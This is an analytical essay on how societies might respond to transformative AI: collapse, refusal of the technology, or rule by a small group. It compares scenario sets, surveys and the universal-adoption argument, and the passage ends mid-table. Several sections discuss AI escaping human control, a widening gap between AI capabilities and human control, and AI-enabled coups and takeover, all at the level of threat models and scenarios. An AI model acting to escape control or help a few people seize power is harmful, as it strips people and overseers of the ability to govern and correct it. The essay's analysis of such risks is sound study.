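# Societies after transformative AI: collapse, refusal of technology, or rule by a small group

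## The three outcomes and the terms used to describe them

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Nobody knows how societies would respond to it, but three possible outcomes are collapse, deliberate refusal of the technology, and rule by a few people who control it. Two questions are relevant to all three: whether collapse requires nearly everyone to take the same harmful path, and whether people who refuse a technology can survive beside those who use it.

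Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, touched on the second question on the technology podcast Decoder. The interview came out on 22 October 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Bill Gates Predicts Some People May Live 'Like the Amish'* (2026). Gates said that a lot of humanity "may choose not to live at the technological frontier", because of what people get from helping each other and from coming up with unique ideas. Amanda Harding, who quoted the passage in The Daily Wire, reported that he cited groups such as the Amish as a precedent. The Amish are a Christian people of North America who admit new technology only within the rules of their churches. Gates had selective use in mind, in which people keep childcare, cooking, sport and art for themselves even if machines do them better. He described this choice without recommending it.

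Holdout groups (communities that refuse a technology while the society around them adopts it) do not show that much of humanity could live the same way, because they are small minorities inside rich industrial economies. Gates himself said that such groups are not large. In the same interview he said that unless people choose to slow AI down massively or stop it, robots will build houses, grow food and perform surgery, and most goods and services will need no human labour. If he is right, a holdout group would have little to sell that the surrounding economy needed, but it would still need land and money for taxes.

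### How near transformative AI is

By October 2026 no AI system had changed society on the scale of the industrial revolution, and informed people disagreed about whether one soon would. In NPR's *As AI execs worry publicly, Bill Gates would like a word*, an interview from September 2026, Gates said that models were becoming able to help with biological attacks and cyberattacks "right now", and that models due later in the year were far more powerful. On Decoder he said that AI had so far reached white-collar work and that humanoid robots would take it into physical work fairly soon, though IBTimes UK adds that he was unsure when capable robots would arrive. He said in conversation that he expects about 20 years of disruption before a period of abundance. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026), also from September, is more cautious. It says that many catastrophic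 scenarios depend on capabilities that nobody has yet demonstrated, or on conditions that may never arise, and it does not assume that anyone will build a general AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), by contrast, saw a serious chance of AI far smarter than humans within a decade in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*.

Some of this spread comes from people asking different questions. MacAskill and Moorhouse use the term artificial general intelligence (AGI) for a system that outperforms at least 90 per cent of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. This definition is based on ability, whereas transformative AI is defined by its effect on society. A system that passed every test of ability could leave society much as it was if its makers kept it in a laboratory, and a less able one might transform society if every office and factory used it.

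In the best-known account, AI transforms society by speeding up research. According to MacAskill and Moorhouse, global research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year because it depends on the number of trained people. The supply of machine thinking grows much faster. On their figures from early 2025, the computation used in notable training runs rose about 4.5-fold a year, and better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result about threefold a year, for a combined yearly gain of more than tenfold. Improvements after training added perhaps another factor of three. Once machine research effort rivals human effort, the total starts to grow at close to the machine rate, and a century of technological progress could fit into less than ten years. The inputs are uncertain (for the 4.5-fold figure, the 90 per cent interval over 2022–2024 ran from 1.5 to 11.8), and MacAskill and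 Moorhouse concede that fields with slow or expensive experiments would lag behind. The need to build factories and pass laws would also delay a discovery's effect on society.

One thought experiment shows what rapid technological progress would do to politics by compressing the years from 1925 to 2025 into a single decade. The Second World War then lasts about seven months. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev. Technology speeds up but human thought and parliamentary schedules do not, so serious blunders become more likely. The thought experiment proves nothing about AI, but it explains why people who expect fast progress also worry about irreversible decisions.

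### Collapse, extinction and loss of control

Collapse is a large and lasting loss of the institutions, production and knowledge that a society runs on, with many people still alive. For example, a country has collapsed if nobody there can repair the electricity grid any longer and its courts, currency and technical schools are gone, but not if it only loses power for a week.

Sienicki and Sienicki separate three end states that popular writing often conflates. Extinction means that no living human remains. Irreversible civilisational collapse means that humanity has permanently lost the capacity to keep or restore a viable civilisation, although people may survive. Permanent disempowerment means that humanity has lost any meaningful influence over its long-term course and any realistic way to regain it, though people may still be healthy and materially well off. Their definition of collapse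 is narrower than the one above because it requires that recovery be permanently impossible. A collapse followed by recovery two centuries later would not count, though the distinction would matter little to the people living through it. They also note that recovery need not mean rebuilding today's institutions.

Collapse does not necessarily lead to extinction, because people live in scattered places and in very different circumstances, and some can adapt to conditions that would kill others. Anyone arguing that extinction would follow therefore has to explain why none of these populations would survive. Sienicki and Sienicki describe the path to extinction as a series of steps: a hazardous use of AI has real effects, the effects spread, attempts to intervene fail, a catastrophe on the scale of civilisation follows, and then recovery fails too. Each step needs its own evidence. Proof that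 AI could black out a continent, for example, would support the early steps but not the claim that recovery would fail.

Loss of control can also happen more quietly, when people hand consequential decisions to AI systems, gradually lose their own ability to decide, and eventually have no realistic way back. Delegation alone is not loss of control, since a town that lets software run its traffic lights can still switch the software off and hire someone. To discuss the danger in general terms, the same paper defines a gap, G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t). C_AI(t) is what AI systems can do at time t that matters, and C_control(t) is the combined ability of developers and governments to understand, limit and interrupt them. The gap widens if C_AI grows faster than C_control. But neither quantity has an agreed unit, a widening gap may still leave a safe margin, and a constant gap may already be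 dangerous. The formula is shorthand and can't be used to calculate a date or a probability.

### Refusal and concentrated rule

Refusal is a deliberate choice by a person, a community or a state not to use a technology, or to use it only within set limits. What refusal requires depends on its scale. A parent who raises children without AI tools needs nobody's agreement, but depends on schools and shops that still serve people without them. A community such as an Amish church district can share the burden by running its own schools and giving its members work. A state can write the refusal into law, for instance by closing certain jobs to AI. The safety reviews that Gates wants governments to impose on advanced models are not refusal in this sense, because a model that passes goes into general use.

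A state that refuses a technology faces the risk that its rivals may carry on with it, a difficulty that parents do not face. Gates made a similar point about companies in the Decoder interview, excerpted in *比尔·盖茨最新访谈* (2026) on the Chinese business news site 虎嗅网. He said that OpenAI's original non-profit structure, meant to shield it from commercial temptation, could work only while the world had a single leading laboratory, and that once several compete, none can slow down alone. The same account adds that nobody has a way to verify a simultaneous worldwide slowdown.

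The word "deliberate" also matters in the definition, since many people will go without AI for other reasons. Gates told NPR that AI tools do not yet handle African languages with high accuracy. A farmer who goes without an AI adviser because it does not work in her language has not refused the technology. Her village might look like an Amish settlement to a visitor, but the two would respond differently if the tool improved. A count of people who do not use AI would miss this difference.

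Concentrated rule is lasting control of a society by a very small group whose power rests on AI rather than on the cooperation of many people. An ordinary dictator needs soldiers, tax collectors and workers, all of whom can refuse to cooperate. If machines do this work, the ruler no longer depends on these people, and the population loses a source of influence. Great wealth or market power alone is not concentrated rule. Microsoft, for example, was still subject to the courts in 2000, when a federal court found that it had repeatedly abused its monopoly while Gates ran the company (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). One way to tell the cases apart is to ask what would happen to the rulers if most people withdrew their help.

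MacAskill and Moorhouse list takeover by humans who control superintelligent AI as a danger separate from takeover by the AI itself. Gates made the same distinction on NPR, between bad people controlling AI and AI escaping human control altogether. The distinction can blur, because a ruler who depends on systems he cannot understand may hold power in name only. And if five people decide everything, humanity has kept control in one sense, even though nearly everyone has lost it. MacAskill and Moorhouse think such power would rest on control of hardware and models, so they want democratic countries to share out the data centres and the key parts of chip production, and many parties to keep access to the most advanced models.

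Rule by a small group could begin abruptly with an AI-enabled coup, an illegitimate seizure of power in which AI does work that once needed many human supporters. It could also result from gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence over the economy, state and culture as AI replaces human participation. This would happen if the lost influence passed to a few owners rather than to the AI systems themselves.

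### How the outcomes can combine

The three outcomes are not mutually exclusive. Gates (2026) wrote in *The choices we make about AI now are critical* that AI will be either the greatest equaliser ever invented or the worst source of injustice. Many people who expect superintelligent AI also see only two possibilities. They think humans will be permanently disempowered unless we solve alignment, the problem of making an AI's goals match human ones, and that solving it will lead to a solution to everything else. MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote their paper to argue against this view about alignment. A few hypothetical cases show why it is misleading to treat the three labels as alternatives.

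The three outcomes can coexist or lead to one another. A small group might use AI to run a country but leave a few farming communities alone because they pose no threat and their land is poor. Refusal and concentrated rule would then coexist, but the farmers would keep their way of life only as long as the rulers had no use for the land. Collapse could also bring an elite to power. If a cyberattack cut off electricity, payments and food deliveries for months, the one company whose data centres and robots still worked might feed the cities, receive emergency powers and never give them back. Concentrated rule could also lead to collapse if an elite let human skills lapse for two generations and its machines then failed, leaving nobody who could run a waterworks. Survivors might respond by banning the technology, so refusal would be a result of collapse.

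In cases like these it matters less which outcome has occurred than where the harm falls and whether anyone can undo it.

Self-contained harm falls only on those who adopt a practice, so abstaining protects against it. Someone who follows satellite navigation on every journey may lose the habit of finding the way, while a neighbour who uses a paper map loses nothing. Spill-over harm also falls on people who did not adopt the practice, so abstaining may not protect them. When one household burns rubbish in the garden, even the families who take theirs to the tip breathe the smoke. The same technology can do both kinds of harm. An office whose staff forget how to write without an AI assistant has mostly hurt itself, but a few people who used advanced AI to prepare a biological attack, a danger that Gates raised with NPR, would threaten people who have never touched a computer. Harm can also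 change from one kind to the other. If an ambulance driver loses the habit of finding the way, patients suffer too.

Lock-in is a state of affairs that becomes very hard to reverse. The standard English keyboard layout is a mild case. People learn it because keyboards have it, and manufacturers build it because people have learnt it, so a better layout would have to overcome both habits at once. A much more serious case is a regime that can no longer be removed. Any of the three outcomes can occur with or without lock-in. A collapsed society may rebuild, or it may have lost the knowledge it would need to do so. A state that refuses AI may repeal its ban after one election. Calling an outcome permanent is a prediction, and the evidence for it has to concern whether people could still reverse the outcome, including who could organise, with what resources, and against whom.

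### What kinds of evidence exist

No society has yet lived with transformative AI, so all the evidence is indirect. Scenario exercises and surveys show what informed people consider plausible, but their answers can shift with the wording of a question. An argument can expose a hidden assumption, such as that all harm is self-contained, but cannot establish how often the assumption holds in the world. Formal models make the reasoning exact. The modeller chooses rules for how groups compete and derives which groups survive, so the result is only as good as those rules.

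The observational evidence has a different weakness because it comes from societies that still needed people. Historians can trace how states fell apart and how societies gave up technologies, but the records favour literate societies, and none of the cases involved machines that could replace most labour. Data on coups and autocracies describe rulers who depended on human soldiers. Field studies follow communities over decades, counting how many children stay and recording what the families live on, but those communities sell to customers who need their goods and live under governments that tolerate them. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that evidence for one step of a pathway does not support the whole pathway, and this applies to hopeful pathways as much as to catastrophic ones. A thriving Amish settlement is good evidence that people can keep to limits on technology, but it provides very little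 evidence about whether an economy that didn't need human labour would leave them room to do so.

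## Scenario exercises and surveys

A scenario describes one possible future in enough detail that readers can check whether its parts are consistent. Scenario writers normally produce several at once, so that a government or company can look for plans that would work in all of them. *Scenarios in Computing Research* (2025) describes methods ranging from numerical predictive models to explorations of desirable futures. Scenario sets show which combinations of collapse, refusal and concentrated rule people have considered or overlooked, while surveys measure how likely or desirable people think an outcome is.

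### Archetypes and crossed uncertainties

One way to build a set of scenarios is to start from archetypes, a few basic plots that cover most stories about the future. In *Four images of the future*, James Dator, a political scientist who taught futures studies at the University of Hawaii, sorts all such stories into continued growth, collapse, a disciplined society and transformation. According to the School of International Futures (SOIF), he arrived at the four by analysing images of the future that people already held. An analyst can apply them to any subject. In an example from the Institute for the Future (IFTF), a student works out what the family would look like under each one.

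Collapse is one of the four futures in this scheme, and the extract in FoAM's *Four Generic Futures* says that it is not the worst case and that each of the four has good and bad features. Refusal fits best under discipline, which FoAM describes as survival, conservation, fair distribution and fundamental values. But a ruler can also impose discipline. *The Workflow as Medium* (2025), which applies the four futures to AI, warns that paternalistic AI could lead to a highly efficient disciplined society that puts stability before people's freedom to act. A federation of Amish-like villages and a surveillance state would therefore both count as discipline, although the first is refusal and the second may be rule by a small group.

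The Global Scenario Group, which the Stockholm Environment Institute convened in 1995 to study what a sustainable world would require, divided its archetypes more finely, into three broad paths with two variants each. *Great Transition* (Raskin, Banuri and colleagues, 2002) brought the group's work together. In Conventional Worlds, today's values and economy spread, led by markets (Market Forces) or governments (Policy Reform). In Barbarization, crises overwhelm both markets and governments, and lead either to Breakdown, which is collapse, or to Fortress World, where an elite protects itself by authoritarian rule while most people live in misery outside. Great Transitions lead to a fairer global civilisation or to Eco-communalism, a world of small, self-reliant local communities.

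Breakdown, Eco-communalism and Fortress World correspond roughly to the three outcomes, except that the elite in Fortress World doesn't need AI to rule. The group also considered how one scenario might lead to another. *Journey to Earthland*, an essay on the website Resilience, says it is hard to see how an interdependent world could become thoroughly eco-communal without first passing through Breakdown. This claim is about the whole world, so a few such communities could still exist without a collapse.

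Members of the group later doubted that the world would ever settle into a single scenario. In an essay shared by MAHB (2022), an environmental network at Stanford, Paul Raskin recalled that the group had seen all six at once in the world of 2002, with failed states as signs of Breakdown and new social movements as the beginnings of a Great Transition. In *The Coming Struggle*, Banuri (2022) agreed with colleagues that the threat of Fortress World and Breakdown was growing. Lautensach, writing for the Great Transition Initiative, expected a patchwork, with small fortresses living off the territory around them and eco-communal islands trying to hold off the breakdown. The fate of holdout groups would matter most in such a patchwork. Lautensach hoped that communities could hold out, but the six scenarios include no mechanism that determines whether a fortress would leave the islands alone.

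Scenario writers can also take two important open questions and combine their possible answers to get four futures. *Four Futures* (2016), by the American writer Peter Frase, assumes that machines will do most work and asks whether resources will be plentiful or scarce and whether society will be equal or hierarchical. Frase calls an equal society with plentiful resources communism, and one with scarce resources socialism. Under rentism, a hierarchical society could have plentiful goods, but the owners of patents and copyrights charge everyone else for access to them. Under exterminism, society is hierarchical and resources are scarce. The rich no longer need workers, so they wall themselves off and may eventually kill the people outside.

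Frase's two hierarchical futures are close to concentrated rule, and exterminism shows why it matters whether a ruler needs other people's labour. But Frase assumes automation in all four futures, so nobody in them can refuse it, and collapse is not one of the four. Both omissions follow from the method, which varies only two factors and holds the rest constant.

### A set built by elimination

In *Projections of Earth's technosphere*, Haqq-Misra, Profitiliotis and Kopparapu (2024) tried to avoid such blind spots by combining many variables and discarding the combinations that made no sense. They wanted to know what traces of a technological civilisation an astronomer might detect from another star. Earth has the only known technosphere (the infrastructure and machines a civilisation builds and runs), so they wrote scenarios for Earth 1,000 years from now.

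They began with three features of world society. The economy could be one of scarcity or plenty; one actor, a few, everyone or nobody could hold political power; and society could be hierarchical or not. This gives 2 × 4 × 2 = 16 combinations. They then scored each pair of values from 0 to 3 for consistency and removed combinations containing inconsistent pairs, such as rule by one actor in a society without hierarchy. Three combinations remained. Five features of technology, such as whether machines could act on the world without a human in the loop, gave another 360 combinations, of which eleven remained. Together the two full lists allow 16 × 360 = 5,760 possible worlds. After grouping similar technologies and rejecting pairings whose underlying values clashed, the researchers had ten worlds.

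For each of the ten worlds, the researchers worked out a history, a population and how people met needs such as food and protection, then derived the technology from these. Claude, Anthropic's language model, drafted arguments for and against the pairs and wrote first descriptions of the worlds. The researchers corrected its mistakes and made the final judgements. They accept that another team could start from the same combinations and describe different worlds.

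Early choices limit which scenarios the set can contain. The researchers excluded human extinction and civilisations at a turning point from the start, and every combination with "rule by none" failed the consistency test. Collapse therefore appears only as something people have lived through, though they may face it again.

Four of the ten worlds are still growing. In "Big Brother is Watching", an autocrat rations scarce resources on a closely monitored Earth, and in "Wild West", competition for scarce resources widens the gap between rich and poor. "Sword of Damocles" has a finely tuned life-support system that could fail at any time. In "Deus Ex Machina", a sentient AI leaves to build across the solar system, and the gifts it leaves behind let the humans on Earth live in plenty. Three worlds have become stable without collapsing: "Golden Age", with abundance and decentralised power; "Transhumanism",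 in which people have re-engineered nature and some experiment with changing themselves; and "Out of Eden", in which supporters and opponents of technology have separated. The last three involve collapse.

In the scenario "Living with the Land", high technology has passed its peak. People live by subsistence with simple tools and move with the seasons. Their rituals and oral traditions discourage the use of technology, but this refusal follows a loss that nobody chose. Haqq-Misra and colleagues consider this way of life sustainable over the long term. It supports 400 million people, about a twentieth of the 7.9 billion they give as today's population.

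"Restoration" also begins with a catastrophic collapse and the loss of advanced technology. Its people respond by repairing the damage to nature, making most of their tools locally and sharing knowledge through regional networks. They keep radio and light their settlements mostly at dusk and dawn to keep the night sky visible. Power is widely shared, and the population is 4 billion. Their use of technology within limits is closer to Amish practice than life in "Living with the Land" is.

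In "Ouroboros", named after the snake that eats its own tail, an AI catastrophe lets a class of oligarchs gain power and extract what they can from the Earth. Tools improve in specialised areas while knowledge of whole systems decays. The richest build bunkers underground and on the moon, and everyone else can only hope that technology will keep things stable. The civilisation has about 30 billion people and is heading for its third collapse, with rule by the oligarchs a likely cause.

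"Out of Eden" is the most relevant of the ten to holdout groups. The opponents of technology have Earth to themselves and set their own limits to growth, while its supporters live in orbit and deep space. But in this scenario there is plenty for everyone, and the more powerful side wants to live elsewhere. Neither would be true for a farming community that shares a river with a data centre.

Haqq-Misra and colleagues make no claim that any of their ten scenarios is more probable than another, so the three that involve collapse do not imply a 30 per cent chance of collapse. They give the example of radio signals, which leak into space in nine of the scenarios, and point out that this does not mean 90 per cent of technological civilisations would leak them.

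Two of the same researchers later helped to model the scenarios numerically. In the model that Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis (2026) present in *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*, a civilisation starts with a stock of resources and uses a fixed amount each year. It collapses when the stock runs out or a random disaster strikes, lies dormant for some decades, and restarts with a fraction of the original stock. The "Living with the Land" scenario begins with 600 units and uses 2.5 a year, so it lasts 240 years. After each collapse it lies dormant for a century and restarts with 60 units, which last 24 years. Over 1,000 years this comes to about 384 active years, which matches the average of 38 per cent that Blanco and colleagues report from 200 runs. "Restoration" is active for 57 per cent of the time and "Ouroboros" for 87 per cent. All three scenarios collapse in every run.

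These results depend on numbers that Blanco and colleagues chose to suit the stories, and they say the values do not come from observation. They describe "Living with the Land" as a low-impact society but gave it the highest rate of resource use of all ten scenarios. At 0.5 units a year instead of 2.5, its stock would last 1,200 years and it would not collapse in the simulated period. "Out of Eden" never collapses because they set both its resource use and its risk of disaster to zero. The model is more useful for comparing causes. In most of the scenarios that collapse, the rate of resource use and the share of resources that people recover afterwards make the largest difference. But the model has a single stock for the whole civilisation, so one group cannot collapse while its neighbour survives. The model therefore cannot be used to test whether collapse requires nearly everyone to take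 the same path.

### Scenarios written about AI

The physicist Max Tegmark described twelve possible aftermaths of the race to superintelligent AI in *Life 3.0* (2017), and several involve people who live without it. In "reversion", humanity returns to a pre-industrial life modelled on the Amish. In Tegmark's account, a group with a powerful AI kills most people with an engineered pandemic, and robots then remove the remains of modern technology. In "1984", a surveillance state run by humans bans the research that would lead to superintelligence. "Self-destruction" describes extinction rather than collapse, because humanity dies out from other causes before anyone builds such an AI.

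Tegmark's "libertarian utopia" is gentler. People and machines divide the land into machine-only, mixed and human-only zones, and property rights protect the boundaries. The refusal is voluntary but partial, and it depends on much stronger neighbours continuing to respect those rights. In "reversion" and "1984" the whole world goes without superintelligence, but only because somebody has the power to force everyone else to. Voluntary refusal therefore appears in his scenarios mainly when others keep using the technology.

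A more recent set of scenarios, in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (Barak, 2026), starts from the assumption that things have gone wrong. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI writing in a personal capacity, groups bad outcomes into families that can overlap: catastrophic misuse, loss of control to AI, concentration of power among a few people, a global shift towards authoritarian states, and what he calls a "hot mess", with no single cause. He thinks a good outcome is more likely than not, but if the transition does go badly, he expects a hot mess.

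His example of a hot mess begins with job losses that people blame on AI. The backlash slows data centre construction, computing power becomes scarce, and companies reserve it for their most profitable customers. After terrorists use AI in an attack, the US government keeps new models from the public, so only the laboratories and the security services have them. China starts a secret programme. Eventually one side believes it has a temporary lead and strikes first. In this story, a popular backlash against AI helps to put it under the control of a few people, although nobody set out to refuse the technology or to rule with it.

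The story illustrates a tradeoff Barak sees in restricting access to powerful models, which may prevent misuse but also gives more power to those who keep access. He has similar doubts about pausing AI development. He finds the case for a pause strongest where it would let safety research catch up, but warns that it would be hard to verify. He also warns that it could entrench the leading laboratories, much as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty entrenched the countries that had already tested weapons. His employer, OpenAI, is one of those laboratories, so he is arguing against an advantage it might gain.

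In *How humanity could survive the AI crisis* (2026), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström sees three main ways to avoid extinction by AI. A technical obstacle could halt progress before AI systems can overpower humanity, alignment could turn out to be much easier than expected, or people could stop the race and impose a moratorium until it is safe to continue. He does not claim that the three are exhaustive or separate. For example, an obstacle might delay superintelligence until 2070 and give researchers the decades they need to solve alignment. Some other catastrophe could also destroy civilisation first.

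The moratorium is refusal on a global scale, and it is the only one of Häggström's three routes to survival that people can choose. He argues that anyone who opposes it is implicitly relying on the other two and should say how likely they think those are. That demand is fair, although an opponent might also believe, as Barak does, that a moratorium would bring its own dangers. Häggström allows that a group of powerful decision makers, rather than humanity as a whole, might impose it. Humanity could also survive by any of his routes and still live under concentrated rule, which he names among the problems that would remain even if somebody solved alignment.

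*The Stories We Govern By* (2025) compares several visions of the future. In that of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), technology serves marginalised communities, and people turn down harmful systems even when they are technically feasible, not just as an emergency measure. The paper also covers the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who holds that only technology offers unlimited growth, a view that leaves little reason to refuse any of it.

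### What the sets share and what they leave out

The table shows where each outcome appears in the main sets.

| Set | Collapse | Refusal | Concentrated rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dator | One of the four futures | Possible under discipline | Also possible under discipline |
| Global Scenario Group | Breakdown | Eco-communalism | Fortress World, though without AI |
| Frase | No future of its own | None | Rentism and exterminism |
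| Tegmark | Only as extinction ("self-destruction") | Human-only zones; by force in "reversion" | "1984", where the state bans advanced AI |
| Haqq-Misra and colleagues | "Living with the Land", "Restoration", "Ouroboros" | "Living with the Land"; those who stay on Earth in "Out of Eden" | "Big Brother is Watching" and "Ouroboros", not clearly by means of AI |
| Barak | A possible result of misuse or a "hot mess" | A pause, as a possible remedy | A family of its own |
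| Häggström | Only from a cause other than AI | A moratorium | A problem that survival would not solve |

Rule by a small group appears in nearly every set of scenarios. Refusal of technology is surprisingly common, but it usually follows a collapse or has to be enforced. Voluntary refusal beside a thriving high-technology society is rare, and where it occurs, the scenario includes either property rights that hold or neighbours who move to another part of the solar system. None of the sets explains how a group that refused technology would support itself beside an economy that did not need its labour.

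Most of the sets also give the whole world a single label, which makes it hard to imagine a harmful practice ruining one country while another avoids it. The patchwork that Lautensach expected is an exception. Putting everyone in a scenario on the same path assumes that the practice is adopted everywhere, an assumption that should be examined in any argument about collapse.

The agreement between the sets is weaker evidence than it seems, because their authors borrow from one another. Dator drew his four futures from images already in circulation. Haqq-Misra and colleagues labelled their combinations with his archetypes and used a language model that had presumably been trained on many earlier stories. Barak discusses both *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, and the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A plot may appear in seven sets partly because people already know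 it.

Adding events to a scenario makes it easier to picture but less probable, since all of the events have to happen. If a scenario has ten steps and each has an 80 per cent chance given the ones before it, the whole scenario has a chance of about 11 per cent. Yet people tend to judge more detailed scenarios to be more probable. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed this in 1983 with professional forecasters. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would then break off relations. The second group gave the higher estimate, although its event was a special case of the first group's.

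*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports the same dispute about *AI 2027*. Its defenders say that critics of a scenario with specific milestones have to name the step they find implausible, while sceptics reply that plausible steps can add up to an implausible whole. Both are right, because a detailed scenario helps readers find the weak point in an argument but is a poor way to estimate how likely the outcome is. The *AI 2027* team has since moved its median estimates later, towards 2030.

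### What people expect and want

*Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues, 2024) reports an October 2023 survey of 118 researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences and 396 registered voters in the United States. Respondents rated 18 possible harms from advanced AI. For each, they gave the probability that it would occur in the next decade or two, from 0 to 100 per cent, and rated its impact from "negligible" to "catastrophic". The survey is now dated, since it was conducted less than a year after the release of ChatGPT.

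Both voters and researchers thought that collapse, extinction and an AI-run dystopia were much less likely than harms such as economic disruption or loss of privacy, but would be worse if they happened. Voters rated the 18 harms as both more likely and more severe than the researchers did, and the gap in likelihood was especially wide for the existential ones. More than half of each group wanted international bodies to manage the risks. About 26 per cent of voters and 15 per cent of researchers wanted to leave this to technology companies. Voters were also more inclined to support slowing AI down or pausing it indefinitely.

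The wording of the questions strongly affects what the answers show about the three outcomes. The question on collapse described the fall of human civilisation "resulting in global anarchy", for instance through famine after people lost control of automated food production. Someone who expected collapse in a few countries but not everywhere would have had to give a low answer. Concentrated rule was split between several questions, including one about companies with extreme influence, one about a shift of world power that favours authoritarianism, and one about a dystopia that described AI itself in charge. No question described a small group of people ruling through AI. Respondents may not have distinguished sharply between such outcomes anyway. Among the researchers, ratings of the impact of an AI takeover of government and of civilisational collapse had a correlation of 0.81 (1 would be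 a perfect correlation).

The samples are also a reason for caution. About 1.5 per cent of the 8,000 researchers contacted by Gruetzemacher and colleagues completed the survey, and those with strong views may have been more likely to respond. The voter sample was small, and after weighting to match the electorate it was about as informative as a random sample of 140 people. Respondents also read in the introduction that advanced AI "is expected to transform society", which may have raised their estimates.

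*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a Pew Research Center report, found a similar gap between experts and the public: 56 per cent of the AI experts surveyed expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17 per cent of US adults. Later that year the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, polled US adults about AI that surpasses humans. Sixty-four per cent said it should not be built until it was proven safe, or should never be built, and 5 per cent favoured fast development without regulation.

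That 64 per cent combines people who would accept the technology after a safety test with people who would never accept it, so it does not measure support for refusal. The question is also about what developers should do, whereas Gates's prediction that much of humanity may live away from the technological frontier is about how people would choose to live themselves. A poll that tested his prediction would have to state the drawbacks, such as a lower income or slower medical treatment.

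## Whether collapse needs nearly everyone to take the same harmful path

Most of the scenario sets put the whole world on a single path, so they are little help in thinking about a world where some groups adopt a harmful practice and others do not. Several writers have argued that in such a world the abstainers decide the outcome. The adopters decline, the abstainers survive and have children, and after some centuries most people alive descend from them. This is the universal-adoption argument, which has five premises and a conclusion:

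1. Many groups adopt a practice that makes them decline over several generations.
2. Groups choose independently enough that at least one abstains.
3. The harm is self-contained, so the abstainers do not suffer it.
4. The abstainers can feed and defend themselves while the others decline, and enough of their children go on abstaining.
5. They grow and rebuild before some other disaster overtakes them.
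6. Therefore the practice ends in lasting collapse only if nearly every group adopts it.

The argument is about groups because a lone abstainer usually leaves no successors. Someone who refuses a technology that all the neighbours use still has to find a partner, a school and a job among them. The conclusion applies to the world as a whole, so a single country can still collapse if most of its people adopt the practice. If recovery takes three centuries, about ten generations will live in a collapsed society.

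### Versions of the argument

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, arrived at the argument while trying to explain why astronomers have found no intelligent aliens, a puzzle known as the Fermi paradox. In *Runaway consumerism explains the Fermi Paradox*, Miller (2006) observes that people pursue things that used to go with reproduction, such as sweet food and attractive partners, rather than reproduction itself. Technology can supply these cues without the benefits that used to come with them. Soft drinks, for example, provide sweetness without nutrition, and television stands in for friendship. Miller thinks such technology improves faster than people's resistance to it. A species that gives in to this "Great Temptation" spends more time on its pleasures and less on its children until it dies out. An AI companion that offered affection on demand would fit his description better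 than the games consoles he had in mind.

But people differ in self-control, and some of the difference is heritable. Miller expects families that resist to last longer, and their descendants to become more conscientious and more hostile to virtual entertainment, drugs and contraception. He thought this was already happening among Christian and Muslim fundamentalists and anti-consumerism activists, who would "inherit the earth". His evidence is thin. He notes that by 2005 electronics companies usually topped the patent rankings, rather than makers of cars and aircraft. This shows a change in what companies invent, but not that virtual entertainment leads people to have fewer children.

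Researchers who study the Fermi paradox expect an explanation to apply to every civilisation, a rule that Ćirković (2009) calls non-exclusivity in *Fermi's Paradox*. This rule creates a problem for Miller's explanation. If one old civilisation destroyed itself in a nuclear war, that would not explain why we see no others, because any other civilisation could still have spread through the galaxy. Self-destruction works as an explanation only if all of them destroyed themselves, which would require many separate causes to produce the same result. Ćirković therefore prefers explanations with few independent causes, such as a gamma-ray burst, an explosion in space that could cause mass extinctions across a large part of the galaxy.

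A civilisation that avoided collapse would have had plenty of time to colonise the galaxy. Ćirković gives estimates of 1 million to 100 million years for colonisation, and Earth-like planets are on average almost 2 billion years older than Earth. Miller allows that people like his resisters may have inherited a few other planets. If so, any one of those populations could have filled the galaxy long ago, unless resisters tend to stay at home, which undermines his explanation of why nobody has visited.

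The philosopher William MacAskill makes a parallel point about economic growth in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). If growth stopped in most countries, one society with the right values and institutions could restart it, so a long stagnation would require every society to remain stagnant. He worries that a single global culture would make this more likely. Schliesser (2022), in *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, quotes the book's comparison of history to molten glass, which can be shaped now but may later harden. Even a temporary stagnation would be dangerous. *Book Review*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains that people can already build nuclear weapons and engineer diseases but have little defense against either, so every century at this level of technology carries another risk of disaster.

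The argument has the most data behind it in the case of low fertility. In *Shall the Religious Inherit the Earth?* (2010), the political scientist Eric Kaufmann argued that religious people have more children than secular people, and that strict believers have more than moderate ones. If most children raised in strict groups also stay in them, those groups' share of the population will grow. Other groups decline because their members have small families, and a couple can be happy with one child while their community shrinks.

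The economist Robin Hanson applies the argument to a narrower set of groups. In *Bow To Our Future Overlords*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he predicts that world population will soon fall and the economy will shrink with it. Fewer people produce fewer inventions, ageing populations produce fewer still, and factories lose the savings of large-scale production. The Amish and similar groups refuse much technology and large-scale commerce, which puts them at a disadvantage while everyone around them gets richer. That disadvantage is much smaller when the surrounding economy is shrinking and hardly anyone is inventing anything. Hanson thinks such groups will then take over the world by having more children than everyone else. He admits in *Turn the Ship, or Abandon It* that he used to mock stories in which a small isolated group defeats the wider world. He now expects an economic decline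 lasting several centuries to start in about 40 years.

### How likely everyone is to make the same mistake

Suppose each of N groups independently adopts a harmful practice with probability p. The probability that all of them adopt it is p^N. With p = 0.9 and N = 20, this is about 12 per cent. Even if the practice is so attractive that each group has only a one-in-ten chance of resisting it, there is an 88 per cent chance that at least one group abstains, and on average two of the 20 do.

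| Chance that each group adopts | 5 groups | 20 groups | 100 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | About 1 in a million | Practically zero |
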